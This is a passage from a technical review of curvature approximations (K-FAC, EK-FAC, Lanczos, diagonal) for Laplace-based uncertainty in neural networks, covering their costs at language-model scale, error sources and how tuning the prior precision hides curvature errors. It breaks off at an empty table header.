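Published experiments fit these numbers. Immer and colleagues used the full covariance only on small problems, with networks that had two hidden layers of 50 units each, and switched to K-FAC for image classifiers. Fifen and colleagues computed the exact posterior for a classifier with 11,878 weights, whose matrix takes up 564 MB. The matrix for their larger network, with 672,890 weights, would have taken up 1.8 TB.

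A language model with 8 billion weights, modest by current standards, has a full curvature matrix of 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, or about 256 exabytes. Inverting it would take about 5 × 10²⁹ operations. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would take about 16,000 years.

### Wide layers and large vocabularies

Keeping one exact block per layer hardly helps, because a single layer of a language model has millions of weights. The next table shows the storage for three typical layer shapes.

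| Layer (inputs to outputs) | Weights | Exact block | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 to 4,096 | 67 MB | 1.1 PB | 134 MB | 201 MB |
| 4,096 to 16,384 | 268 MB | 18 PB | 1.14 GB | 1.41 GB |
| 4,096 to 128,000 | 2.1 GB | 1.1 EB | 66 GB | 68 GB |

K-FAC stores m² + q² numbers for a layer with mq weights, or m/q + q/m numbers per weight. This ratio is 2 for a square layer, the lowest possible, and 4.25 for a 4,096-to-16,384 layer, a common shape in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) part of a transformer. EK-FAC adds one eigenvalue per weight, which raises the ratios to 3 and 5.25. If all the layers of an 8-billion-weight model fell between these two shapes, EK-FAC would take 96 to 168 GB, compared with 32 GB for the weights themselves.

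A language model's output layer has one output for every word or word piece in the vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 128,000, its output factor has 128,000 rows and columns. Storing this matrix takes about 66 GB, and finding its eigenvectors takes about 30,000 times as many operations as for a factor of width 4,096. Last-layer Laplace, one of the least demanding methods for an image classifier with ten classes, is therefore awkward for a language model. The input embedding has the same number of weights but avoids this problem, because its input is a vector with a single 1 marking the current token. Its activation factor is therefore diagonal and takes 512 KB.

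Most large-scale work avoids the problem by leaving out the output layer. Grosse and colleagues, and later *Steering by Influence* (2026), fitted curvature only to the MLP layers. Other remedies shrink the factors. For example, keeping only the diagonal of the vocabulary factor would take another 512 KB, but it would ignore that the logits of similar words tend to move together.

Grosse and colleagues split each factor of their largest model into two blocks and set the entries between the blocks to zero. This halves the storage for the factors and cuts the compute for eigendecomposition to about a quarter. In a test on a smaller model, the approximation only slightly lowered agreement with full EK-FAC.

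*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) keeps only one factor per layer, discarding the larger one in standard MLP layers. This cuts memory for the 4,096-to-16,384 layer from 1.14 GB to 67 MB. It seriously degrades error bars wherever the discarded factor describes the layer's inputs, because the variance formula uses that factor to identify activations that were rare in training.

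### EK-FAC on models with billions of weights

To compute influence functions, Grosse and colleagues fitted EK-FAC to four language models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. They fitted only the MLP layers, which hold most of the weights, and left out attention. They treated tokens as independent when computing the factors and corrected for this only in the eigenvalues, which they measured on whole 512-token sequences.

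Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of computation but happens only once per model. Afterwards, multiplying a vector by the inverse takes about m²q + mq² operations per layer, as much as running m + q tokens through the layer. The alternative at the time was LiSSA, an iterative solver that multiplies by the curvature matrix on small batches of data. It often needs thousands of steps for each new vector, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. In tests on small networks and the 810-million-weight model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and took at most a tenth of the time, even with the fit included.

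The largest remaining computation in Grosse and colleagues' experiments was the gradient for every candidate training sequence. Computing these gradients for the whole training set would cost as much as pretraining, or millions of dollars. Error bars don't require them, because V(x) uses only the gradients at the new input. But error bars do need a suitable prior precision. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the average eigenvalue, a rule of thumb for influence functions that has no particular justification as a prior. The damping can be changed without a new fit.

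Later implementations cover more of the network. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, used the open-source library Kronfluence to fit EK-FAC to OLMo 2 language models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Their fits include the attention layers as well as the MLP layers, but still omit the embeddings, output layer and normalisation layers. After fitting, processing and storing one training example for the 32-billion-weight model took 0.25 seconds on a single GPU.

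EK-FAC can also speed up an iterative solver. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the ASTRA method uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner, an approximate inverse that corrects the error at each step, and gets better results with less tuning. The solver takes fewer steps when the preconditioner is closer to the true inverse. The solver still has to multiply by the GGN on batches of data for each prediction, so this approach suits a few important predictions better than routine use.

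K-FAC also takes engineering effort. Dangel and colleagues point out that existing packages are often poorly documented, which makes it hard to add new layer types or the eigenvalue correction.

### Keeping the interactions between layers

K-FAC and EK-FAC save memory partly by ignoring interactions between layers. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov, 2026) keeps these interactions in compressed form, with storage proportional to the number of weights. The method arranges the gradient for all d weights of a model, or of a group of layers, into a single matrix with about √d rows and √d columns, ignoring layer boundaries. The average outer product of the gradients then equals a sum of Kronecker products, and the method keeps the r largest terms. An eigenvalue algorithm finds these terms from products of √d × √d matrices, without storing the full d × d matrix.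 The method also replaces the approximate diagonal with the exact one.

Each term of the approximation requires storing about 2d numbers, where d is the number of weights. For 8 billion weights, one term takes 64 GB and the exact diagonal another 32 GB. Yusupov and colleagues built a one-term approximation for the one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model in about 40 minutes on a single GPU. Computing gradients took less than four of those minutes. The time for the rest grows with d^1.5, so that part would take about 23 times as long for a model eight times larger.

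The approximation is loose, though. On a network with 8,000 weights, where Yusupov and colleagues could compute the true Hessian, one term plus the exact diagonal accounted for 17.8% of the sum of the Hessian's squared entries, and sixteen terms for 42.3%. They use the approximation to predict which layers are harmed most when a model is compressed, and a rough estimate of the curvature works well for that.

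Error bars would need more than was computed in the timed runs. The method uses observed labels, so it approximates the empirical Fisher. The timed runs used only 20 batch gradients, which can capture curvature in at most 20 directions. A sum of several Kronecker products with a replaced diagonal also cannot be inverted efficiently, and the construction does not guarantee that it is positive definite.

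Lanczos methods also keep the interactions between layers, but each of their vectors has one entry per weight, so storing 150 of them for an 8-billion-weight model takes about 4.8 TB. The compressed version by Miani and colleagues holds three full vectors during the run, which takes 96 GB. If the compressed vectors had a million entries each, storing 150 of them would take only 600 MB.

Computation is harder to reduce. Each Lanczos step takes about two gradient computations per example, so 150 steps take about as much work as 300 gradient passes over the data. This is impractical on the full pretraining data of a language model, so the curvature has to be estimated from a sample. The average curvature per example in the sample must then be multiplied by the number of examples in the full dataset to give the posterior the right width. Even after this scaling, any direction that the sample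 misses will appear to have no curvature.

Among methods that don't assume some weights are independent, sampling by optimisation has been scaled furthest. In *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, Antorán Cabiscol (2024) applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights, trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The full matrix over the weights would take 2.5 petabytes, and the equivalent matrix over training outputs would have 1.2 billion rows and take 5.8 exabytes. A posterior sample takes 100 MB. For a model with 8 billion weights, a sample would take 32 GB, the same as the weights, and each sample would still need its own optimisation run.

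### Why prediction is often the bottleneck

Fitting and inverting happen once, but prediction takes new computation for every input. For linearised variances, the main difficulty is the Jacobian, which has a row for every output and a column for every weight. Each row takes one backward pass. At half precision, or 2 bytes per entry, one row takes about 2 GB for the smallest model that Heo and colleagues used and 62 GB for the largest. At 4 bytes per entry, a row for an 8-billion-weight model takes 32 GB. With a vocabulary of 128,000, that model's full Jacobian for one next-token prediction would take 128,000 backward passes to compute and 4.1 PB to store.

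If only a few outputs matter, the memory needed falls in proportion. A multiple-choice question with four possible answers needs four rows, or 128 GB. The rows also compress well for short texts, because each layer's gradient is a sum of one outer product per token, so its rank is at most the number of tokens. For a 20-token prompt and a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, the gradient can be stored as 20 activation vectors and 20 gradient vectors, or 163,840 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Multiplying by the damped inverse removes this exact low-rank structure, but Grosse and colleagues found that rank-32 approximations of the result caused negligible error in the influence scores of their 52-billion-weight model.

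Heo and colleagues compress gradients much further, from 62 GB to 116 KB per example for the largest model. They multiply each gradient by (G + τI)^(−1/2), keep its components along a limited number of directions, and store only the signs of the final coordinates and a scale for each layer. Before compression, the squared length of the multiplied gradient is exactly the linearised variance jᵀ(G + τI)⁻¹j used for error bars. However, the compression keeps the directions with the most curvature, which matter most for comparing training examples, and discards the flat directions, where most of the variance of an unfamiliar input lies.

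Sampling avoids the Jacobian but needs a full forward pass for every sample. With ten samples, generating a 200-token answer takes 2,000 passes instead of 200. Drawing each sample from a K-FAC posterior also requires multiplying a random matrix by the eigenvectors on both sides. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, this takes as many operations as running 8,192 tokens through it. Reusing the same samples for many inputs spreads this compute across them, but storing each sample takes as much memory as the model.

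Immer and colleagues mention a shortcut called local reparameterisation, which samples a layer's outputs instead of its weights. For an input a, the layer's output Wa is Gaussian, so a sample takes q random numbers instead of mq. The saving is greatest when each input passes through the layer once. In a language model, all tokens in a text share one uncertain weight matrix, so sampling each token's output independently would lose the correlations between outputs.

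The sampling method of Antorán and colleagues also avoids computing the Jacobian. Each sample takes one forward-mode pass, regardless of vocabulary size. The samples must be stored, and the variance estimate has sampling noise. With ten samples, the estimated standard deviation of an output is typically off by about a quarter.

### Prediction in a single pass

*Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no samples. It passes a mean and a covariance through the network instead of a single set of activations. At a linear layer, it assumes the incoming activations are independent of the layer's weights, computes the mean and covariance of the output, and treats the output as Gaussian. At an activation function g, it replaces g with its tangent at the mean, which multiplies the standard deviation by the slope of g there.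 For classification, it then applies the probit formula to the final logits.

If the weights have independent uncertainties, the variance of output k of a linear layer, leaving out the bias, is

Var[hₖ] = Σᵢ (E[aᵢ]² Var[Wₖᵢ] + Var[aᵢ] E[Wₖᵢ]² + Var[aᵢ] Var[Wₖᵢ])

The first term is the uncertainty of this layer's weights, the second is the uncertainty from earlier layers, and the third is their product. In the network w₁w₂x with both weights at 1 and a prior precision of 1, the diagonal approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.5. At x = 1, the first layer's output has variance 0.5, and the second layer's has variance 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. Sampling the weights and running the original network would also give 1.25 on average, while the linearised variance with the same diagonal matrix is 1.0. The method therefore matches sampling here, including the extra 0.25 that comes from combining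 a posterior for the linearised network with the original network's outputs.

The cost depends on the structure of the covariance. With a diagonal approximation, and if only the variances are needed, an m-by-q layer takes on the order of mq operations, the same as an ordinary forward pass. Li and colleagues report little to no overhead in practice. A full covariance for each layer raises the cost to m²q², or 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer. Their K-FAC routine rebuilds only the covariance blocks needed at each step, so it never stores the full matrix in memory.

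Li and colleagues tested the method on networks up to the size of vision transformers and GPT-2, an early language model. Attention layers needed extra approximations because their softmax function turns a Gaussian input into an output that is far from Gaussian. They therefore hold the queries and keys, which determine how much each token draws on the others, fixed at their means and let only the values vary. The resulting error bars omit uncertainty about which earlier tokens the model should attend to.

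## Does a more accurate curvature estimate give better uncertainty?

A more accurate curvature estimate usually gives slightly better error bars, but standard scores such as NLL and ECE improve much less than the estimate does, and a crude approximation sometimes scores better than a finer one. These scores miss many kinds of error in the variance. Practitioners also tune the prior precision after fitting the curvature, which can compensate for a wrong curvature matrix on familiar inputs but leave the error bars wrong on unfamiliar ones.

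### Where K-FAC's error comes from

K-FAC approximates the Hessian in four steps. It replaces the Hessian with the GGN, drops the interactions between layers, restricts each layer's eigenvectors to a Kronecker product, and computes the eigenvalues from the two factors instead of measuring them. EK-FAC takes only the first three steps and measures the eigenvalues. Hong and colleagues measured how much error each step adds in small tanh networks, using Digits, a set of 1,797 images of handwritten digits with 64 pixels each.

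To measure error, they multiplied the gradient v of a training example by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, which would return v if the inverse were exact. The error is the squared length of the difference between the result and v, divided by the squared length of v. They also tested how well each matrix worked for data attribution, which estimates how training examples affected a prediction. They retrained the network on random halves of the training set, about 5,000 times per setting, and ranked the resulting changes in the predictions. The score is the correlation between that ranking and the one that influence functions predict.

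The table shows each step's share of the total increase in error and of the total loss of attribution quality for networks with eight layers of 16 units. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | Error, 100 | Error, 1,000 | Quality loss, 10 epochs | Quality loss, 100 | Quality loss, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.04% | 72% | 19% | 5% |
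| GGN to one block per layer | 6.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% | 26.8% | 50.7% | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 58.1% | 41.0% | 18% | 24% | 39% |

K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues added most of the error after 10 and 100 epochs. After 1,000 epochs they added 41%, and the restriction on the eigenvectors added more. The 1,000-epoch figures are the relevant ones because Laplace approximations start from fully trained networks. By correcting the eigenvalues, EK-FAC therefore probably removes less than half of K-FAC's error.

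Ignoring interactions between layers mattered more in deeper networks. After 100 epochs, it accounted for 7% of the error at a depth of one layer, 9% at four and 13% at eight. In a one-layer network, doubling the width from 16 to 32 units raised that share from 7% to 20%. These shares depend heavily on the network, and Hong and colleagues caution that transformers and convolutional networks may behave differently.

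The size of an approximation error poorly predicted how much it reduced attribution quality. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the GGN accounted for under 4% of the error but 72% of the loss in attribution quality. After 1,000 epochs, dropping the interactions between layers accounted for 8% of the error and 47% of the loss. More accurate matrices still gave better attributions in nearly every comparison, but the differences narrowed as training converged.

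### What attribution results say about error bars

Laplace approximations use the same matrices, so they have the same errors. K-FAC's eigenvalues are still wrong, and the interactions between layers still grow with depth. But findings about how much each error matters in other uses of the inverse do not carry over to uncertainty.

Hong and colleagues measured the error on training gradients. Each such gradient combines rows of the training Jacobians, so it has no component along directions that leave the training outputs unchanged. The variance for an unfamiliar input comes largely from those directions, and this test does not measure the error along them.

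Their inverse also differs from a Laplace covariance because they added no prior precision and set the inverse to zero wherever an eigenvalue was below 0.0001 in absolute value. For the linear model with nine observations at (1, 0), this gives diag(0.11, 0), which implies certainty about the second weight, which the data don't constrain.

A larger prior precision also makes the variance less sensitive to curvature errors. In the earlier one-weight example, K-FAC estimated a curvature of 4 where the true value was 8. With a prior precision of 1, this error raises the variance from 0.11 to 0.20. With a prior precision of 100, it raises the variance only from 0.0093 to 0.0096.

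Finally, the attribution score compares rankings. If an approximate inverse were ten times too large in every direction, the ranking of the training examples and the score would stay the same, but the error bars would be about three times too wide.

### Curvature from a small sample of the data

Estimating the curvature from a small batch of training examples introduces another error before any of these steps. A randomly chosen batch gives an unbiased estimate of each entry of the matrix, but it overestimates the curvature in the directions that look steepest in that batch.

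If a linear model has ten weights and 1,000 training examples, and a different 100 examples constrain each weight, the true curvature is 100 for every weight. One randomly chosen example, scaled up by 1,000 to represent the full dataset, gives a curvature of 1,000 for one weight and 0 for the other nine. With a prior precision of 1, that weight's variance is then 0.001 instead of 0.0099, and the other nine have a variance of 1, about a hundred times too large. The matrix is correct when averaged over many draws, but each draw exaggerates the curvature along its own steepest direction.

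Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, found the same effect in a convolutional network that classifies photographs into 100 categories. They took the 100 directions of highest curvature in the GGN from a batch of 512 images. Along these directions, the curvature measured on the same batch was roughly ten times the value for the full training set, while the curvature measured on other batches was about right. The eigenvalues hardly differed between batches, so the bias came from the eigenvectors, which varied. The bias was smaller for larger batches and larger for deeper or wider networks.

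Their remedy is to take the eigenvectors from one batch and measure the curvature along them on another, where it should not be systematically extreme. In the ten-weight model, a second random example constrains the same weight one time in ten, so the average measured curvature is 1,000/10 = 100, the true value. EK-FAC is similar but corrects a different error, and it leaves the batch bias in place if it measures the eigenvalues on the batch that supplied the eigenvectors.

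Tatzel and colleagues tested the two-batch remedy with K-FAC Laplace approximations on CIFAR-10, halving the batch size to keep the total computation similar. The two-batch version closely matched a K-FAC posterior fitted to all 40,000 training images, across five orders of magnitude of prior precision. The single-batch version performed erratically at low prior precisions, where the covariance depends most on the curvature.

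### Comparison with an exact posterior

The direct test is to compare approximate posteriors with the exact one. Fifen and colleagues did this for a convolutional network with 11,878 weights, trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten categories. The table shows their scores on test images. The KL divergence compares the exact and approximate distributions over the ten logits, averaged over the images. Their own method, the corrected Lanczos covariance, adds an estimate of the missing variance to a truncated Lanczos inverse.

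| Method | NLL | ECE | KL from the exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights, no Laplace | 0.2613 | 0.0275 | – |
| Diagonal | 0.2536 | 0.0152 | 5.25 |
| K-FAC | 0.2604 | 0.0260 | 0.98 |
| Nyström, 500 directions | 0.2543 | 0.0191 | 7.90 |
| Best subspace of 1,000 directions | 0.2518 | 0.0163 | 1.44 |
| Best subspace plus prior variance | 0.3509 | 0.1142 | 4.55 |
| Corrected Lanczos, 1,000 directions | 0.2499 | 0.0168 | 0.016 |
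| Exact Laplace | 0.2498 | 0.0154 | 0 |

The exact posterior improves the NLL by 0.0115 over the trained weights alone. The corrected Lanczos covariance achieves nearly all of that gain, and the diagonal achieves two thirds. K-FAC achieves less than a tenth, although its KL divergence is less than a fifth of the diagonal's. The diagonal has a slightly better ECE than the exact posterior, although its KL divergence is one of the worst in the table.

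The direction of the errors helps to explain K-FAC's poor scores. Its total predictive variance was about 44% above the exact value, while the diagonal's was about 19% below. The KL divergence, with the exact distribution first, penalises too little variance more than too much. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so K-FAC's ECE probably barely changed because it replaced the trained network's overconfidence with underconfidence of a similar size.

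The differences in NLL are small, and the standard errors over five seeds are mostly between 0.002 and 0.005. Fifen and colleagues write that only the random parts of each approximation varied between seeds. The trained weights alone involve no random approximation, yet their NLL has a standard error of 0.0047, so some of the variation must be common to all the methods. The published figures therefore don't show how reliable the difference between any two methods is. There is much less doubt about the differences in KL divergence, which are factors of hundreds.

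The "exact" posterior is also an approximation. Fifen and colleagues computed the GGN from 200 training images and multiplied it by 250 to represent the full training set. They fitted the prior precision by marginal likelihood on the same images and multiplied it by 250 too, which gave about 350. Scaling both terms by the same number produces the posterior for 200 images with every variance divided by 250. The true posterior for the full dataset would have a different shape, because the data would count for more relative to the prior. A GGN from 200 images should also suffer from the batch bias that Tatzel and colleagues describe. The experiment therefore shows how faithfully each method reproduces one particular posterior, which may not be the best one for this network.

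Fifen and colleagues may also have put K-FAC at a disadvantage. For the subspace methods that use K-FAC, they fitted it to the 200 images without the factor of 250, so its curvature was too small relative to the prior. They call this choice conservative, but it favours their own method by handicapping competing ones. Their description doesn't make clear whether the stand-alone K-FAC posterior used the same fit. If it did, the missing factor would help to explain that posterior's excess variance.

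### When adding the prior variance fails

The "best subspace plus prior variance" method has the worst NLL in the table, far worse than the trained weights without any Laplace approximation. It takes the 1,000 directions that account for the most predictive variance and gives every other direction its prior variance. The method resembles the simple repair for a truncated Lanczos inverse but uses a different set of directions.

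As in the linear model, the best subspace tends to leave out the steep directions, which then get a prior variance that is far too large. In the FashionMNIST network, this raised the ECE to 0.114, four times that of the trained weights.

Fifen and colleagues tested the repair on CIFAR-10 with a network of 672,890 weights. Finding the best subspace would have taken too much computation, so they built one with K-FAC and added prior variance to it. With 200 directions, adding the prior variance lowered the NLL from 0.3718 to 0.3595 and the ECE from 0.045 to 0.033. Without it, the same subspace was barely better than the trained weights, which had an NLL of 0.3762. Restoring the variance of the flat directions helped far more than improving the choice of steep ones.

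Fifen and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the low rank of the CIFAR-10 GGN, but the choice of subspace is a more likely cause. On CIFAR-10, the K-FAC curvature was small next to a prior precision of about 2,900, so the method selected the directions that change the outputs most, and those are mostly the steep ones. The CIFAR-10 GGN has curvature in at most 2,000 directions, but the same limit applies to the FashionMNIST GGN, which also came from 200 images with ten outputs each. At least 9,878 of the FashionMNIST network's 11,878 directions therefore had exactly the prior variance too.

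The predictive metrics also differ little between methods on CIFAR-10. The KL divergence was 0.36 for the diagonal approximation, 0.39 for K-FAC, 0.38 for Nyström and below 0.0001 for the corrected Lanczos covariance with 500 directions. Their NLLs, in the same order, were 0.3684, 0.3715, 0.3600 and 0.3573, with standard errors of about 0.015. The Nyström approximation had almost the same KL divergence as K-FAC, and its NLL was lower by less than one standard error.

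### Why a poor posterior can score well

ECE compares average confidence with average accuracy, so it cannot detect whether a method is less confident on the inputs the network is more likely to get wrong. Suppose a two-class network is right on 90% of familiar images and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and the test set has equal numbers of both. A method that gives 90% confidence to the familiar images and 60% to the unfamiliar ones has an ECE of zero. A method that gives 75% confidence to every image also has an ECE of zero, because the network is right 75% of the time overall, but its confidence doesn't show which images are harder.

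NLL does differ between the two methods, at 0.50 for the first and 0.56 for the second. But it does not reflect other errors, because the class probabilities depend on only part of the covariance. The usual multi-class probit formula shrinks each logit according to its own variance and ignores the covariances between logits.

For example, let two logits have means 2 and 0 and variance 1 each. If their correlation is 0.99, the gap between them is nearly certain, and the probability of the first class should be about 0.88. If they are independent, the gap has a variance of 2 and the probability should be about 0.82. The probit formula gives 0.84 in both cases. Under this formula, an approximation that wrongly treats the correlated logits as independent would have exactly the same NLL as the correct distribution, despite a KL divergence of 1.96 from it.

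A covariance error that leaves the NLL unchanged can still matter for other uses. Active learning, which chooses the next examples to label, often relies on how predictions vary together. So do decisions that depend on several predictions at once.

### Evidence from other networks

Krämer and colleagues compared Lanczos with a diagonal approximation on an image classifier with 4.1 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet. They tuned the prior precision by marginal likelihood on a tenth of the training images and allowed each method 150 matrix-vector products. They tested out-of-distribution detection on photographs of places, measuring how often an ImageNet image received higher confidence than one of these photographs.

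| Score | Lanczos | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | −154,475 | −876,444 |
| Log-likelihood on test images | −66.5 | −5,260.9 |
| Out-of-distribution score (0.5 is guessing) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ECE | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Lanczos had the best score on every metric except ECE. Its ECE of 0.5 is very poor, since it means that confidence and accuracy differ by 50 percentage points on average. The diagonal's 0.2 is better, but a lower ECE does not imply higher accuracy. A classifier that is always wrong with 20% confidence has an ECE of 0.2, while one that is right 80% of the time with 30% confidence has an ECE of 0.5. Krämer and colleagues list no accuracies beside these scores, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

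Part of the gap in marginal likelihood comes from the diagonal approximation itself. The determinant of a positive definite matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries, so for the same weights and prior precision, the diagonal approximation overstates the determinant and understates the marginal likelihood.

Krämer and colleagues also had to estimate the diagonal, because computing it exactly would have taken 4.1 million matrix-vector products. The estimate multiplies the matrix by a random vector of 1s and −1s, then multiplies the result by the same vector, entry by entry. For the matrix [10 9; 9 10], one random vector gives either 19 or 1 for both diagonal entries, and these average to the correct value of 10. With 150 products and strong interactions between weights, the noise can be large. A diagonal computed directly from per-example gradients might have done better. The experiment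 also used only one training run.

The choice of structure made little difference in a much smaller problem. In *Uncertainty-Driven Embedding Convolution*, Lim, Noh and colleagues (2025) applied last-layer Laplace approximations to models that convert text into vectors for search, and tested one of these models on the two-class task of deciding whether a passage answers a query. The ECE was 0.063 without a Laplace approximation, 0.036 with a diagonal approximation and 0.028 with K-FAC. Accuracy was 83.57% in all three cases.

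Lim and colleagues conclude that K-FAC gave no measurable improvement over the diagonal approximation. K-FAC's ECE was about a fifth lower, but they report no error bars, so the difference could be noise. Treating up to six layers as uncertain instead of one left the ECE between 0.035 and 0.038. The amount of fitting data made more difference. Fitting the diagonal on a tenth of the roughly 7,500 examples raised the ECE to 0.051, and using a hundredth raised it to 0.061, almost the same as with no Laplace approximation. These results cover only ECE on inputs similar to the fitting data, where a diagonal approximation is most likely to look adequate.

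In *Addressing the Inconsistency in Bayesian Deep Learning via Generalized Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) fitted a network with two layers of seven units to 100 noisy points on a cubic curve and plotted the error bars from four curvature approximations. K-FAC gave the narrowest error bars, followed by the diagonal, EK-FAC and then full blocks for each layer, which gave the widest. They suggest, as a preliminary hypothesis they don't test, that finer approximations give wider error bars.

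K-FAC does not fit this pattern, because its error bars were narrower than the diagonal's even though it keeps some interactions between weights and the diagonal keeps none. On FashionMNIST, however, K-FAC's total variance was larger than both the diagonal's and the exact value. K-FAC's error therefore changes direction from one problem to another, so no fixed correction factor can remove it.

### How tuning the prior precision hides curvature errors

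Most practical comparisons tune the prior precision separately for each method, so the tuned value partly reflects errors in the curvature estimate it is added to.

Consider again the linear model θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with nine observations at the input (1, 1). With a prior precision of 1, the exact variance is 0.11 at (1, 1) and 2 at (1, −1), while the diagonal approximation gives 0.2 at both. Suppose someone tunes the diagonal method's prior precision on held-out data at (1, 1), and the exact variance there gives the best NLL. Raising the prior precision to 10 lowers the diagonal variance at (1, 1) to 2/19, or 0.11, which matches the exact value. The diagonal method now does as well as the exact method on every held-out score, but its variance at (1, −1) has also fallen to 0.11, which is 19 times too small instead of 10 times.

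Tuning one number can correct the variance along one direction, or the average variance over many, but not errors that differ between directions. Tuning it on familiar data corrects the variance where data are plentiful and may worsen it elsewhere. Adding some unfamiliar inputs to the validation set would reveal the problem in this example, if they resemble those the model will receive later.

Tuning the prior precision by marginal likelihood needs no held-out data, but it uses the same approximate matrix, so errors in the matrix affect the result. MacKay's update sets the prior precision to γ/‖θ‖², where γ is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. If the nine labels average 2 and the network trained with a weight decay of 1, ‖θ‖² is about 1.8. The exact GGN has eigenvalues 18 and 0, so γ is 18/(18 + τ), and the update settles at a prior precision of about 0.54. The diagonal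 approximation has two entries of 9, so γ is 18/(9 + τ), almost twice as large, and the update settles at about 1.0. With these tuned values, the variance at (1, −1) is 3.7 under the exact GGN and 0.2 under the diagonal.

At the same prior precision τ, the diagonal of any GGN has at least as many determined directions as the full matrix, where the number of determined directions is the sum of λ/(λ + τ) over the eigenvalues λ. Each diagonal entry is a weighted average of the full matrix's eigenvalues, and λ/(λ + τ) flattens as λ grows, so averaging the eigenvalues first cannot reduce the total. If the trained weights are held fixed, maximizing the marginal likelihood therefore gives the diagonal approximation a prior precision at least as large as it gives the full matrix. A larger prior precision narrows the error bars in flat directions, where the diagonal approximation usually already gives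 too little variance.

Tatzel and colleagues found that the tuned prior precision depends on the quality of the curvature estimate. On CIFAR-10, it was much larger for K-FAC from a single batch than for K-FAC from the full training set. The larger value may compensate for curvature that the batch missed, even though the batch also overestimates the steep curvature and so already makes the posterior too narrow in those directions. In the ten-weight model, one example leaves nine weights with a variance of 1 instead of 0.0099, and this excess causes most of the error in the predictions. A prior precision of 101 corrects those nine variances exactly and changes the tenth only from 0.0010 to 0.0009.

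Some methods also adjust a temperature. Chen and colleagues multiply the curvature of the data term, G, by a temperature T and leave the prior precision τ unchanged, so the covariance becomes (T·G + τI)⁻¹. Setting T to 2 has the same effect as counting every training example twice. They found that a well-chosen T improved predictions on data like the training set, but the best value depended strongly on how they approximated the Hessian.

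The one-weight examples of K-FAC show why. Where K-FAC gave a curvature of 4 instead of 8, a temperature of 2 corrects the error completely. Where it gave 4 instead of 0, the correct temperature would be 0, so no single temperature works for a network with both kinds of error. Chen and colleagues also report that the method was vulnerable to shifts in the data, as one would expect when the temperature is tuned on familiar inputs.

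Comparisons are easier to interpret if they report two sets of results, one with the same prior precision for every method and one with the prior precision tuned separately for each. In the first set, differences between methods come from the curvature. The second set shows what a practitioner would get on data like the validation set. Fifen and colleagues report a single prior precision for each dataset, so their KL divergences measure curvature error directly.

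When the network is too large for the exact matrix, conjugate gradients can compute the exact variance for a few inputs at the tuned prior precision. In the two-weight example, checking a few unfamiliar inputs would have exposed the diagonal method's error. At (1, −1), it gives a variance of 0.11, while the exact variance at the same prior precision of 10 is 0.20. The tuned prior precision is also part of the error, since the correct variance at that input was 2 at the original prior precision of 1.

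## What errors remain when the curvature is exact?

Even with an exact curvature matrix, the uncertainty estimate still relies on a Gaussian around one trained network and a prior that people usually choose for convenience. These choices cause errors that a better matrix cannot remove, and some of these errors are larger than the differences between curvature methods.

### A straight Gaussian in a curved valley

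The network f = w₁w₂x computes the same function whenever the product of its weights is the same. The pairs with product 1 form a curve through the trained weights (1, 1), but a Gaussian spreads along straight lines. A step along the flat direction to (1 + t, 1 − t) changes the output at x = 1 to 1 − t², while the linearised network still predicts 1. In the earlier example with a prior precision of 1, a step of one standard deviation moved the weights to about (1.71, 0.29) and halved the output. With the first weight at 1.71, the second would have to be about 0.59 to stay on the curve.

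More data at x = 1 shrink the variance along the steep direction (1, 1) but leave the flat direction with its prior variance. Even with unlimited observations, all labelled 1, the sampled networks would output 0.5 on average. With one observation, raising the prior precision to 10 brings the average to 0.99, but it also cuts the variance of every flat direction to a tenth. In a larger network, some of those directions supply the uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.

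Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, explain why Laplace samples underfit in terms of reparameterisations, which are changes to the weights that leave the training outputs the same. In a network that is linear in its weights, these changes form the null space of the GGN, the directions with zero curvature. Each Laplace sample adds a change to the trained weights, and the part of that change inside the null space gets its variance from the prior alone. This part doesn't affect the linearised network's training outputs, but it spoils the original network's fit, because there the reparameterisations form a curved surface that only touches the null space at the trained weights.

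If this account is right, sampled networks should underfit less when the null space is smaller. Roy and colleagues tested this by adding training data while keeping the network's size fixed, and the underfitting became less pronounced.

Linearising the predictions does not remove every effect of reparameterisation. The weights (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) compute the same function, but with a prior precision of 1 the linearised variance at x = 1 is 0.81 for the first pair and 0.67 for the second.

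### Following the curve in small steps

Roy and colleagues replace the single Gaussian step with a random walk of many small steps. The walk recomputes the GGN after each step, so its path adapts to the local curvature, and the original network can make the predictions. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking only one step. The version they tested moves only along directions that change the training outputs. The table shows its accuracy on test images in ten classes, where guessing scores about 10%.

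| Dataset | Weights | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
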